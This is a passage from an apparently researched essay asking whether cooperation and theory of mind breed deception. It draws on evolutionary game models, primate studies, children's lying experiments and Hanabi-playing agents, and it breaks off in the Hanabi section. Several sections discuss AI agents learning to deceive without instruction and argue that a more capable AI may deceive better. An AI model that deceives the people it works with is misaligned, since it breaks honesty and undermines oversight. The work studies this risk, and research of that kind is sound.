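*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict the result for competition. It uses the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns, and each either ends the game by taking 80% of a pot of money, leaving the rest to the other player, or passes. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass. If the first player takes immediately, the split is 0.4 to 0.1. If both players pass all four times, the first gets 6.4 and the second 1.6. But the second player would rather take 3.2 on the last turn than pass and get 1.6. Expecting this, the first player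 should take one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first turn. In experiments, people usually pass a few times before taking.

Each simulated player had a belief about when others would take the money and reasoned a set number of steps about how to respond. When players occasionally made reasoning mistakes, second-order players became the most common, and players who reasoned many steps deep were rare. Evolution also favoured optimists, who believed that others would pass for a long time but planned to take the money a little sooner than that. When Lenaerts and colleagues kept the pot constant, so that waiting added nothing to share, players with no theory of mind dominated and took the money early.

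The constant pot makes this second game purely competitive, like hide-and-seek, yet the two favour opposite extremes. This is probably because in hide-and-seek, no place is better than another until a player predicts where the opponent will go. In the constant-pot game, taking immediately secures half the money, so a prediction adds little. So even a purely competitive game favours mind-reading only if it matters what the other player will do, and that can matter just as much when the players are on the same side.

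The exact depth of reasoning that evolves in the centipede game is less certain. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the rate of mistakes and the strength of selection to match human experiments. When they tried two other plausible ways for players to reason, the best match to the data had most players reasoning one step ahead or not at all. Negotiation also mixes shared and opposed interests. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) reports that reasoning about what others believe about one's own thoughts helps most when the situation is hard to predict.

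### Mind-reading that protects cooperators

A theory of mind can also help cooperators to choose whom to help. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff fully, and values each other player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. For player *i*, the utility is

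*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σ *B*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ,

where the *R*s are payoffs, *B*ᵢⱼ is the probability that *i* gives to *j* being the same type, and the sum runs over all the other players.

Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3. The agent helps if 3*B* is more than 1, where *B* is the probability it assigns to its partner being like itself, so *B* must be more than a third. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start *B* at one half, so the agent begins by helping and stops if its partner's behaviour lowers *B* to a third or less.

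Judging a partner takes more than first-order theory of mind. If Alice refuses to help Bob, she may be selfish, or she may be a reciprocator who believes that Bob is selfish. Bob can tell these cases apart only by considering what Alice believes about him. Simple strategies such as tit-for-tat treat both kinds of refusal alike.

The Bayesian Reciprocator's extra understanding gave it an advantage that didn't require deception. It became the most common type against purely selfish and purely altruistic players once each pair played at least three rounds. With nine rounds, it stayed ahead until nearly 30% of actions were mistakes. It also did better than tit-for-tat and several other well-known strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and kept cooperation going under conditions where those strategies lost out to constant defection.

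Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues go further and say that the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". That seems too strong. The selfish player in their simulations does whatever pays most in the current round, so it never invests in a good reputation. A more patient one could help until its partner trusted it, then defect when the stakes were high. The Bayesian Reciprocator might be slow to react, because the surer it is of a partner, the more readily it attributes a defection to error. The false cooperators in McNally and colleagues' simulations show that strategies of this kind can evolve. None of the rivals that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe plays this way, so their claim hasn't been tested against the kind of strategy most likely to refute it.

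*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* models a game in which a buyer's choices reveal its preferences to a seller, and both have a recursive theory of mind. When each maximises its own reward, the buyer learns to choose in ways that disguise its preferences, and the seller learns to distrust those choices. The designers supplied the theory of mind, so the result doesn't show that trade would create one. But agents that already had it, and had a reason to hide something, learned to deceive without being separately instructed to.

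### What lets deception last

Deceit becomes less effective as it spreads in McNally and Jackson's model, but other assumptions are possible. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) studied a public goods game with 100 players. Five players at a time choose whether to contribute 1 to a pool, which is tripled and shared equally among the five. Each contribution therefore returns 0.6 to everyone in the group, including free-riders. When some contributors could give up part of their own payoff to punish free-riders, these punishers made up almost the whole population.

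Then they added deceivers, who escape punishment by looking like contributors while contributing nothing. Contributing strategies fell to about 19% of the population, open and hidden free-riders together rose to 62%, and the rest stayed out of the game.

In this model, deceiving is easier when trust is high, and trust is higher when fewer players openly defect. Deceivers look like cooperators, so they help sustain the trust that makes deceiving easier. Unlike open defection, deceit doesn't make further deceit harder, so the model lacks the check that McNally and Jackson relied on.

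When Sarkadi and colleagues added investigators, who looked for deceivers and left open defectors to other players, cooperation barely changed. It recovered to 77% only when the same players targeted both deceivers and open defectors, and players always copied more successful strategies. With weaker copying, it reached 28%. Even the arrangement that reached 77% failed against deceivers with perfect communication skills, but this follows directly from the model's assumptions, because its formula sets the cost of deceiving to zero at perfect skill.

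The results also depend on what the players care about. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, report an earlier finding by Sarkadi and Peter Lewis that deception is evolutionarily stable when agents want to do better than others, but not when they care only about their own payoffs. For example, a trick might lower the deceiver's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 3. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would have no reason to use it, but one that wants to beat the victim would, because it gains 2 relative to the victim.

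Song and colleagues' own model uses this relative measure of payoffs. Its players are deceivers, truth-tellers who never check what others say, and investigators who give up some payoff to check. In the main version, deceivers score 0.1 more than truth-tellers, truth-tellers 0.25 more than investigators, and investigators 0.15 more than deceivers, so the three types keep replacing each other. Lowering the basic payoff deduction for deceit from 0.4 to 0.1 would put deceivers ahead of both other types, and raising it to 0.6 would put them behind both.

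Song and colleagues then added AI agents that never changed strategy. Adding permanent truth-tellers backfired, because deceivers never ran out of easy victims. When these agents made up 13% of the players on a square grid, about 85% of the others became deceivers. Permanent investigators worked better. When they made up 29% of the players, about 66% of the others came to tell the truth.

Deceivers and investigators can also compete at reasoning about each other's minds. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that in models with fixed depths of reasoning, a shallower agent can't correctly infer a deeper one's intentions. According to Song and colleagues' summary of *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, a better theory of mind helps agents see through deceivers, which puts pressure on deceivers to think more deeply. Humphrey's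 ratchet works in much the same way.

### When players share a reward

In all these cases, the deceiver gains something that its victim or its group loses. Suppose we change McNally and Jackson's game so that each player receives the pair's total payoff instead of its own. With *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5, two cooperators now score 2 each. A deceiver who fools a cooperator scores 1 − *d*, less than half of what it would have scored by cooperating. Cooperators have no reason to be choosy about whom they help, since helping adds 1 to the total whoever receives it. Players also have no reason to deceive in order to beat their partners, because the two scores are always equal.

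In games about messages, shared interests similarly remove the reward for lies that hurt the team, but not for every false statement. *When Less is More* (2025) points out that the payoffs in such games determine what kind of lie is possible. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, studied senders who have information and receivers who must decide whether to believe them. If a lie would harm both players, senders quickly become honest and receivers learn to believe them. If it would help the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders lie and most receivers don't believe them. If it would help both, lying can become rare, common or anything in between, depending on the exact payoffs.

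Players who share a reward may still need to model each other. Much of the difficulty in the battle of the sexes would remain if neither player cared where they met, since each would still have to guess where the other was going. An agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar partners has to solve this problem each time, whereas a fixed pair can rely on habit. McNally and colleagues suggest that among closely related animals, selection may favour unconditional helping, which requires no strategic reasoning. They note that the most cooperative species tend to be either very intelligent or, like ants and microbes, not very intelligent at all.

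If coordination does build a theory of mind, the players in Devaine and colleagues' model could turn it against others without evolving further. They use the same procedure in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game, and in hide-and-seek, and only the payoffs differ. A second-order player that evolved in the first game could therefore fool zero- and first-order opponents in the second. This is possible only because the modellers gave every player a general method for predicting others, which a network that learns to coordinate from scratch may never acquire.

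## Evidence from animals

In McNally and Jackson's model, cheats have a reason to deceive when cooperators choose whom to help. If the same is true of real animals, species that cooperate in more ways should also deceive each other more often. Researchers have tested this by comparing field records across primate species. Others have run experiments on how apes use what they know about a partner or a rival.

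### Deception in the field

Most of the field records come from a catalogue that Byrne and Whiten published in 1990. They asked experts on many primate species for cases of tactical deception, in which an animal gains an advantage by using normal behaviour in a way that another is likely to misread. The observers themselves decided which cases counted.

Byrne and Nadia Corp used these records in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), which covered 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory, deceived more often, even after Byrne and Corp allowed for how much researchers had watched each species. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. Byrne thinks deceit depends on quick learning and social knowledge. These would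 also help an animal choose allies, so records of skilful cooperation might have shown a similar relationship with neocortex size.

McNally and Jackson added newer records and a measure of cooperation. They gave each species one point for each of three behaviours that researchers had seen in it: forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for others' young. They tested whether this score predicted deception in 24 species, controlling for the number of papers published about each species and its neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain). They also accounted for how closely the species are related, because close relatives tend to be alike and so don't count as independent evidence.

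| Predictor of deception | Free-ranging animals only | All records, including captive animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation score (0 to 3) | 0.96 (*p* = 0.010) | 0.72 (*p* = 0.005) |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (*p* = 0.20) | −0.04 (*p* = 0.93) |

McNally and Jackson used logarithms of the deception rates, so a coefficient of 0.96 means that each additional kind of cooperation is associated with roughly 2.6 times as much deception. The standard error is 0.34, so anything from about 1.3 to 5 times is plausible.

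The neocortex may still matter. In free-ranging animals its estimated effect is positive, but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or large. Cooperation still predicts deception when neocortex ratio is held constant, so the link probably isn't just a matter of large-brained species doing more of both.

McNally and Jackson call their result initial support rather than an authoritative test. Nearly all the records of deception are anecdotes, which observers' expectations may have biased. Scoring cooperation as present or absent is also crude, since a species that shares food occasionally gets the same score as one that shares it every day.

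Even perfect records would measure only how often animals deceive, which depends on opportunity and inclination as well as ability. Animals that share food have more occasions to cheat over food, whether or not they understand each other better. McNally and Jackson's prediction also rests on opportunity, because they treat each new form of cooperation as another game in which to cheat. They also think deliberate deception is probably very rare in other species.

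### Which way the cause runs

Cooperation may have come first and made deceit worthwhile. Or primates may have become socially astute through rivalry, then used their knowledge of who supports whom to form coalitions. Something else, such as living for years with the same companions, could also have increased both cooperation and deceit.

Accounting for how species are related doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show which trait changed first. Path analysis can go further by comparing different diagrams of what causes what. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, used it to argue that neocortex size predicts the size of a species' groups. That would fit a history in which larger brains made larger groups possible, instead of larger groups favouring larger brains. But path analysis can only show which of the diagrams researchers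 propose fits best, and McNally and Jackson didn't attempt one for cooperation and deceit.

Comparing individuals of the same species avoids some of these problems. Byrne cites a study of Australian magpies in which birds from larger groups learned better. The birds share an evolutionary history, so it can't explain the difference. Life in a larger group may improve learning, but better learners might also be more likely to end up in large groups. Distinguishing these explanations would require moving birds between groups.

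### Do cooperative breeders deceive more?

Marmosets and tamarins share infant care extensively, so they would make a good test. If cooperation of any kind encourages deceit, they should deceive more than related monkeys that share care less. If only conditional cooperation does, they may not, because they have no reason to fool a relative who would help anyway.

McNally and Jackson's results can't distinguish these possibilities. Shared care contributes only one of the three points in a species' total score, and they didn't test it separately. Only seven of their species were New World monkeys, the group that includes marmosets and tamarins. Adding shared care to the other two behaviours may also be a mistake. Shultz and Dunbar found that "reproductive cooperation", their term for a set of behaviours mostly linked to monogamous pairs, varies separately from most other social traits. If shared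 care belongs to that set, the total score mixes two different things.

In birds, cooperative breeding may not always go with advanced social cognition. Byrne notes that some crows and parrots show signs of understanding other minds, though their long-term groups are usually no larger than a pair. The few birds that live in larger groups are often cooperative breeders, and they seem to have smaller brains. But a pair raising chicks also cooperates closely, and brain size doesn't measure deceit. Whether cooperative breeders deceive more than other species is an open question.

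### Brains, groups and diet

Field records rarely show whether a deceiver understands its victim or has just learned a trick that works. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, tried to distinguish the two with a game of hide-and-seek. They tested 39 animals from seven species: ring-tailed lemurs, two kinds of macaque, mangabeys, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees. A familiar caregiver hid food in one hand, and the animal got the food if it chose that hand.

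A computer chose which hand the caregiver put the food in. In one condition, it followed a random sequence that favoured one hand 65% of the time. In the other two, it played like the zero-order and first-order players in Devaine's earlier simulations, choosing the hand where it predicted the animal would not look.

The animals did well against the random sequence but tended to lose to the other two opponents, both of which human adults had beaten in an earlier experiment. Surprisingly, species with larger brains did worse overall. Devaine and colleagues think the apes mistook the caregiver, who fed them every day, for a partner. Choosing the same hand each time helps a partner know where to put the food, but it also makes you easy for a rival to beat.

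Devaine and colleagues then compared each animal's choices with ten models of learning. In six of these, the learner treats the other player's moves as intentional. The average probability that an animal was using one of those six was 0.25 for mangabeys and 0.81 for chimpanzees. Across the seven species, it rose with brain volume (*r* = 0.75, *p* = 0.03) but not with group size (*r* = −0.22, *p* = 0.69).

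This evidence is interesting but fragile. It covers only seven species, and when Devaine and colleagues compared brain volume and group size directly, brain volume was only a marginally better predictor (*p* = 0.07). Group size may matter in narrower comparisons, such as the one among lemurs in Scientific American's *More Friends Make Lemurs Better Thieves*.

The model that best fit the apes' choices also assumes only modest social reasoning. In this model, a player learns how its choices influence the other player but has no beliefs about the other's beliefs. The player tends to repeat its choices when it takes the other for a partner. None of the four simpler models included a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the result, so an ape repeating its choices out of habit might have looked like one trying to cooperate.

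Larger brains may not have evolved for social life. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) allowed for body size and ancestry and found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Several measures of social life, including group size and mating system, didn't predict brain size. According to DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, two earlier studies both claimed to support the social explanation, but one linked the largest brains to monogamy and the other to groups with several males and females.

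Later work again links primate brain size to social life as well as diet. *Why big brains?* found the most consistent links with diet and other ecological traits, but also some with social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, concluded that both matter, and suggested that the demands of digesting leaves may have kept leaf-eaters' brains small. That would explain the link with diet without assuming that finding fruit takes intelligence. Smaglik, in *Bigger Brains Don't Make for Better Foragers*, describes a study in which larger-brained primates were no more efficient at finding fruit than smaller-brained mammals. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that brains grew in species that relied on large groups for protection from predators, but only if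 those species also ate more fruit.

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure brain size differently. Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 analyses and found that social behaviour tends to correlate with the absolute size of the brain or neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body.

This dispute matters because general learning ability could improve both cooperation and deceit without selection for either. Similarly, an AI system could become better at deceiving because it is more capable in general, whatever it has practised.

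### How apes treat partners and rivals

Some of the clearest evidence of social cognition in chimpanzees comes from contests over food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access* describes an experiment with a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. The subordinate could see two pieces of food, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece, even before the dominant had started towards the other. Some waited until the dominant had left or looked away, and others made greeting gestures or sexual offers, apparently as a distraction. Hare, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (2006) that chimpanzees also sometimes conceal things from a human competitor.

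In one task in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) hid food under one of two cups. A helpful human pointed at the right cup, while a competitive one reached for it but couldn't get the food. Chimpanzees worked out where the food was only when the human was competing. *Understanding of cooperative and competitive motives* (Herrmann, 2006) suggests that chimpanzees don't realise that a person who points is trying to inform them.

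However, the human's friendliness isn't the only difference between the two versions. A chimpanzee only has to assume that the human wants the food too to understand the reaching, but to understand the pointing, it has to assume that someone would share useful information without getting anything in return, which chimpanzees aren't known to do for each other by pointing.

Chimpanzees are skilled at hiding food, but they don't seem to hide bad behaviour. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that chimpanzees shared and stole just as much when a groupmate was watching as when they were alone. This fits poorly with the idea that chimpanzees evolved to deceive cooperators, because the deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model benefit by hiding that they cheat.

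Other experiments test whether apes will inform a partner who lacks information. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups and received the food if a human partner found it. A barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the experimenter hid the food. In half of the key trials, the barrier had a window, so the partner could see where the food went. The partner then waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was.

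The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the partner hadn't seen the food. When he had seen it, their odds of pointing were less than a third as high. One of them, Nyota, also did a control test and pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he wasn't just reaching for the food. The sample was very small, with only three animals. Catherine Crockford, who found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls when groupmates haven't noticed a snake, told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three" bonobos showed the effect.

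Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a simpler explanation for the bonobos' pointing. In earlier trials, the bonobos had learned that a partner who saw the food being hidden would find it without help. When the partner hadn't seen it, a bonobo that didn't point got food only a third of the time. The bonobos could therefore have learned when to point from the rewards they got. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but that doesn't rule out earlier learning. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), they accept that their experiment alone can't show that bonobos represent a partner's ignorance. The animals may want the food and not know whether the partner will find it.

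Knowing that someone hasn't seen the food would also help in deceiving them. But the bonobos only worked with a helpful partner, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would point a rival to the wrong cup.

*Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) tested twelve apes with both a partner and a rival. Each ape chose part of an apparatus, either in full view or behind a barrier, and a second ape then tried to make the same choice. In the cooperative version, both apes got food if their choices matched, so the first ape did best to choose in view. In the competitive version, the first ape got food only if the choices differed, so it did best to choose behind the barrier. Like deception, hiding a choice requires attention to what the rival can see, though it isn't quite deception.

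The apes chose in view of their partner in 67.7% of cooperative trials, clearly above the 50% expected by chance. They hid their choice in only 44.1% of competitive trials, which was no better than chance. Hare and Tomasello found the opposite pattern. Grueneisen and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but say the apes may have understood the cooperative version better.

Half of the apes cooperated first and half competed first, which provides a small test of whether practice at cooperating helps an ape hide things from a rival. The published averages imply that the apes that competed first hid their choice in 52% of trials, compared with about 36% for those that had already cooperated. Practice at cooperating may have left those apes with a habit of choosing openly. But each group had only six apes, and the apes that competed first also did slightly worse when they switched to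 cooperating, choosing correctly in about 65% of trials, compared with 71% for those that cooperated first.

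## Evidence from children and adults

Researchers can teach children about other minds and then see whether they deceive more, which is much harder to do with apes. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) did this with three-year-olds in China. Their experiment is the closest human parallel to the question about artificial agents, although the researchers didn't train the children to cooperate.

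### Teaching honest children about minds

Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. The children needed ten candies to keep a sticker they had picked out. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers continued the study with 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

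They then randomly assigned these children to one of two kinds of training, given in six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about beliefs. For example, an adult showed the child a pencil box, asked what was in it, and revealed that it held something else. The child then had to work out what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The other group practised reasoning about quantities.

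Afterwards, the children who had learned about beliefs did better on theory-of-mind tests and lied more in the candy game than the control group. The difference lasted for more than a month. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that both groups lied more and more over six days of testing, with the trained group lying more throughout.

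Every child had the same reason to lie before and after the lessons, so the lessons most likely gave the trained children an ability they had lacked. But the lessons may also have made them more willing to lie. An adult who shows a child a pencil box with something other than pencils inside is playing a small trick, and a child who has seen several such tricks may conclude that fooling people is allowed. The experiment doesn't show which part of the training caused the change.

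The control group's progress suggests that children can also learn this game by trial and error. The experimenter believed them every time, so a child could discover that pointing to the empty cup wins candy, much as Byrne's young monkey might discover that screaming gets it food. Theory of mind may therefore help children learn this kind of lying faster without being necessary for it.

The experiment mainly supports the third of the four links between cooperative training and deceit, that an agent can use a model of others to mislead them. The game itself gave the children a motive to deceive. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who train language models in theory of mind directly. It doesn't show that cooperation would have taught the children the same things. Researchers could test that by replacing the lessons with weeks of joint tasks in which each child knows something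 the other doesn't, and then having the children play the candy game.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on white lies with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds. A research assistant gave each child a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag, said she had chosen it herself, and asked whether the child liked it. At first, all 66 told her the truth. Over the next four weeks, 32 of them discussed stories about characters who misunderstand or trick one another, and the other 34 discussed stories about physical events.

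| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lies (0 to 2), trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| White lies, control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Theory of mind (0 to 8), trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind, control group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |

A white-lie score of 2 means that the child lied and backed up the lie with a plausible explanation. The advantage in lying disappeared along with the advantage in theory of mind, as one would expect if lying depended on theory of mind. But the lessons came close to teaching children to lie. In one story, a girl gets her friend off a swing by saying that the friend's mother wants the friend home. The teacher also asked the class what characters could say to change each other's minds. One teacher taught the whole trained group and another taught the whole control group, so the teachers may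 account for part of the difference.

Learning about minds can also make children harder to fool. In *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026), Li and colleagues ran two studies that simulated a stranger trying to lure a child away. In the first, of 121 children aged three to five, those with a better theory of mind were less likely to be lured. In the second, of 47 three-year-olds, theory-of-mind training reduced the risk of being lured.

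Practice at deceiving may in turn improve theory of mind. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* describes an experiment with 42 other young children who couldn't yet deceive. All played hide-and-seek against an adult on four consecutive days, but the researchers taught only some how to win by deceiving. Those children improved in theory of mind and self-control, while the others didn't. This fits the Machiavellian account, since the children learned about minds by trying to beat someone. However, Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, point out that the final test came only a day after the training, so the improvement may have been brief.

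### How closely lying and theory of mind go together

Outside these training experiments, the link is weaker. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Another meta-analysis from the same year found a correlation of 0.17. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in lying that theory of mind accounts for, which is only about 3–5%. Some of that may be because older children tend to be better at many things.

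The correlation is about as strong for lies that help others as for antisocial ones. It is much stronger for keeping up a lie than for telling one. A child who has secretly peeked at a toy can easily say "I didn't look", but then has to avoid showing that they know what the toy is. Telling a lie depends partly on wanting to, whereas keeping it up depends more on skill, so we should expect this pattern if theory of mind affects capability more than propensity.

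Wang and colleagues tested 104 preschoolers three times, four months apart, to see whether lying or understanding false beliefs comes first. Children who understood false beliefs better than others their age lied more at the next test, even after the researchers controlled for earlier lying, verbal ability and self-control. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or a little less than one extra lie in ten rounds of hide-and-seek. Earlier lying didn't predict later understanding of false beliefs.

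Wang and colleagues conclude that theory of mind has a causal role, but a study of this kind can't show that. Something they didn't measure, such as having older siblings to play tricks on, could have affected both theory of mind and lying. Other studies that followed children over time got different results. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children at similar intervals and found that understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Two simpler kinds of understanding did: that people can want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it. Another study tested children at four and again at six and found no link between lying and theory of mind.

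Zhao and colleagues' result makes sense if hide-and-seek is an easy game to cheat at. A child who realises that the experimenter also wants the candy and hasn't seen where it went has a good reason not to point at it. The bonobos in Townrow and Krupenye's study may have similarly understood what their partner had and hadn't seen, and they used that understanding to help him.

Children tell their first self-serving lies at about two, long before most of them can pass a standard false-belief test. An early lie may just repeat a phrase that has kept the child out of trouble before. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review of research on adults and children, therefore seems to go too far in treating a developed theory of mind as necessary for any dishonesty.

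### Outwitting a partner or copying an adult

If children's theory of mind is mainly a tool for outwitting people, those with more of it should do better in competitive games. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tested this prediction in 280 children in Vancouver, aged roughly three to seven. They set it against the cultural account of human intelligence, which holds that people read minds mainly to learn from each other.

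The child had to divide four stickers between two baskets. An adult opponent then took one basket and left the other to the child. Before playing, the child watched another adult play three rounds against the same opponent, each time putting three stickers in one basket and one in the other. Some children saw a selfish opponent who always took the three stickers, and others saw a nice opponent who always took the one. A child should split the stickers evenly against the selfish opponent, to get two instead of one, but unevenly against the nice opponent, to get three.

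In the first round, 28% of children split the stickers evenly, whichever opponent they had seen. The figure was 62% in a control group that couldn't see how the adults divided the stickers, and 91% among children who had watched an adult split them evenly. So the children mostly copied what they had seen, even when copying lost them stickers. Over four rounds they moved only slightly towards the choices that got them more stickers.

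The adult had also done several pointless things before each split, such as tapping and shuffling the stickers. Children with a better theory of mind copied fewer of these actions, while children with higher general cognitive ability copied more. But neither measure clearly predicted whether a child made the choice that won the most stickers. Baimel and colleagues take these results as evidence for the cultural account and against the Machiavellian one.

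The result is good evidence that children don't automatically use their understanding of other people to beat them, but it is weaker evidence about evolution. The adults' demonstration looked like a lesson in how to play, and copying a lesson is usually sensible when a game is new. The estimates for winning were also so uncertain that theory of mind could still have helped a little. Baimel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the arms-race part of the Machiavellian hypothesis.

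The game also gave children no chance to deceive anyone, since the opponent could see both baskets. In the candy game, lying was the only way to win, and nobody showed the children an honest way to play. This may be why theory of mind made a difference there. A child who understands an opponent may still follow an adult's example.

### When people use the skill against others

Children with a better theory of mind tend to be more helpful and considerate. Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016) found this in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, which combined 76 studies of 6,432 children because earlier results had been mixed. Wang and colleagues cite other meta-analyses in which such children are also more popular and less aggressive. Teaching also draws on theory of mind. Four-year-olds, unlike three-year-olds, reliably choose evidence that will correct a learner's false belief.

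Some bullies may be socially skilled, even if socially skilled children are less aggressive on average. A child who persuades the rest of the class to exclude someone may need to understand people better than a child who hits. But people can be strongly inclined to deceive without being good at it. In an experiment with 110 boys aged 6 to 11, the 53 with behaviour problems were more likely than the others to lie for personal gain, but were worse at it.

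Adults show a similar gap. Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines a cynical view of people with a readiness to manipulate them, and adults who score high on it are often no better than others at working out what people think and feel. This makes more sense if the trait mostly reflects what people are willing to do than if people become manipulative because they understand others well. Manipulative people may also need less insight than they seem to, since one practised trick can work on many victims.

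Losing can also affect how well adults reflect on minds. Colle, Dimaggio and colleagues (2020), in *Do Competitive Contexts Affect Mindreading Performance?*, had 66 adults play a computer game rigged so that they always lost to an imaginary opponent. In interviews straight afterwards, they described mental states, particularly their own, less well than 53 others who had only talked about past failures. The study shows that a test taken under pressure can underestimate what someone understands, but it doesn't show that competition itself gets in the way, because every player lost.

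Moral rules and incentives also affect whether people deceive. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes a guessing game in which preschoolers with a better theory of mind were less likely to cheat. In other studies of such games, however, children with a better theory of mind lied more often and more skilfully. Understanding what an adult expects may help a child follow the rules as well as hide having broken them.

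People judge lies partly by who benefits. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a study of Chinese four- and five-year-olds, suggests that children may predict they will be honest when only they would gain from a lie, then lie anyway because the reward is tempting. When a lie would also help someone else, their predictions match their behaviour better, perhaps because they see less need to hide what they plan to do.

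Cooperation can give people a motive to deceive. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions, covers experiments in which groups could lie to increase their joint profit. People lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as the task went on. Concern for partners seems to encourage these lies, while the wish to appear honest limits them.

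## Agents trained on purely cooperative games

A reinforcement-learning agent can start from scratch and play only games in which all players get the same score, so anything it learns about other players comes from cooperating with them. Children, by contrast, have spent years both cooperating and competing with other people by the time they take part in an experiment. Much of the evidence on what agents trained this way learn comes from a single card game.

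### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players can see every hand except their own, and they share one score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour, or of one number, in a teammate's hand and uses up one of the team's eight tokens. Discarding a card earns a token back. Playing a card that doesn't fit loses the team one of its three lives. A perfect score is 25, one point for each card in the finished stacks.

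*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of theory of mind for AI. By the paper's count, a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs, so players have to read more into a hint than it literally says. Suppose your teammate holds a red 1 that she could play now and a yellow 1 that she couldn't. If you point out her 1s, she may play the wrong one. If you point out her red card, she may work out that it is playable, because you would have had little other reason to mention it. Beginners give and understand such hints in their first game, which suggests that they are thinking about what their teammates know and intend.

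Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, which comes close to deception. In an example from Bard and colleagues (the names are added here), Ann tells Cat that one of her cards is a 2. Cat concludes that it is the white 2, which the team could play now. It is actually the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Ben, whose turn comes before Cat's, can see her card and foresees her mistake. He asks why Ann would cause it, and realises that he must be holding the red 1. He plays it, so Cat's red 2 can now be played.

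Ann has used a true hint, the only kind the rules allow, to create a false belief. The whole team benefits, including Cat, so this isn't deception as defined here. But it shows that a fully cooperative game can reward a player for working out how to mislead someone.

### What self-play agents learned

Whether agents acquire this kind of skill depends on how they train. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with one of the best self-play methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when they played with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when they were paired with each other.

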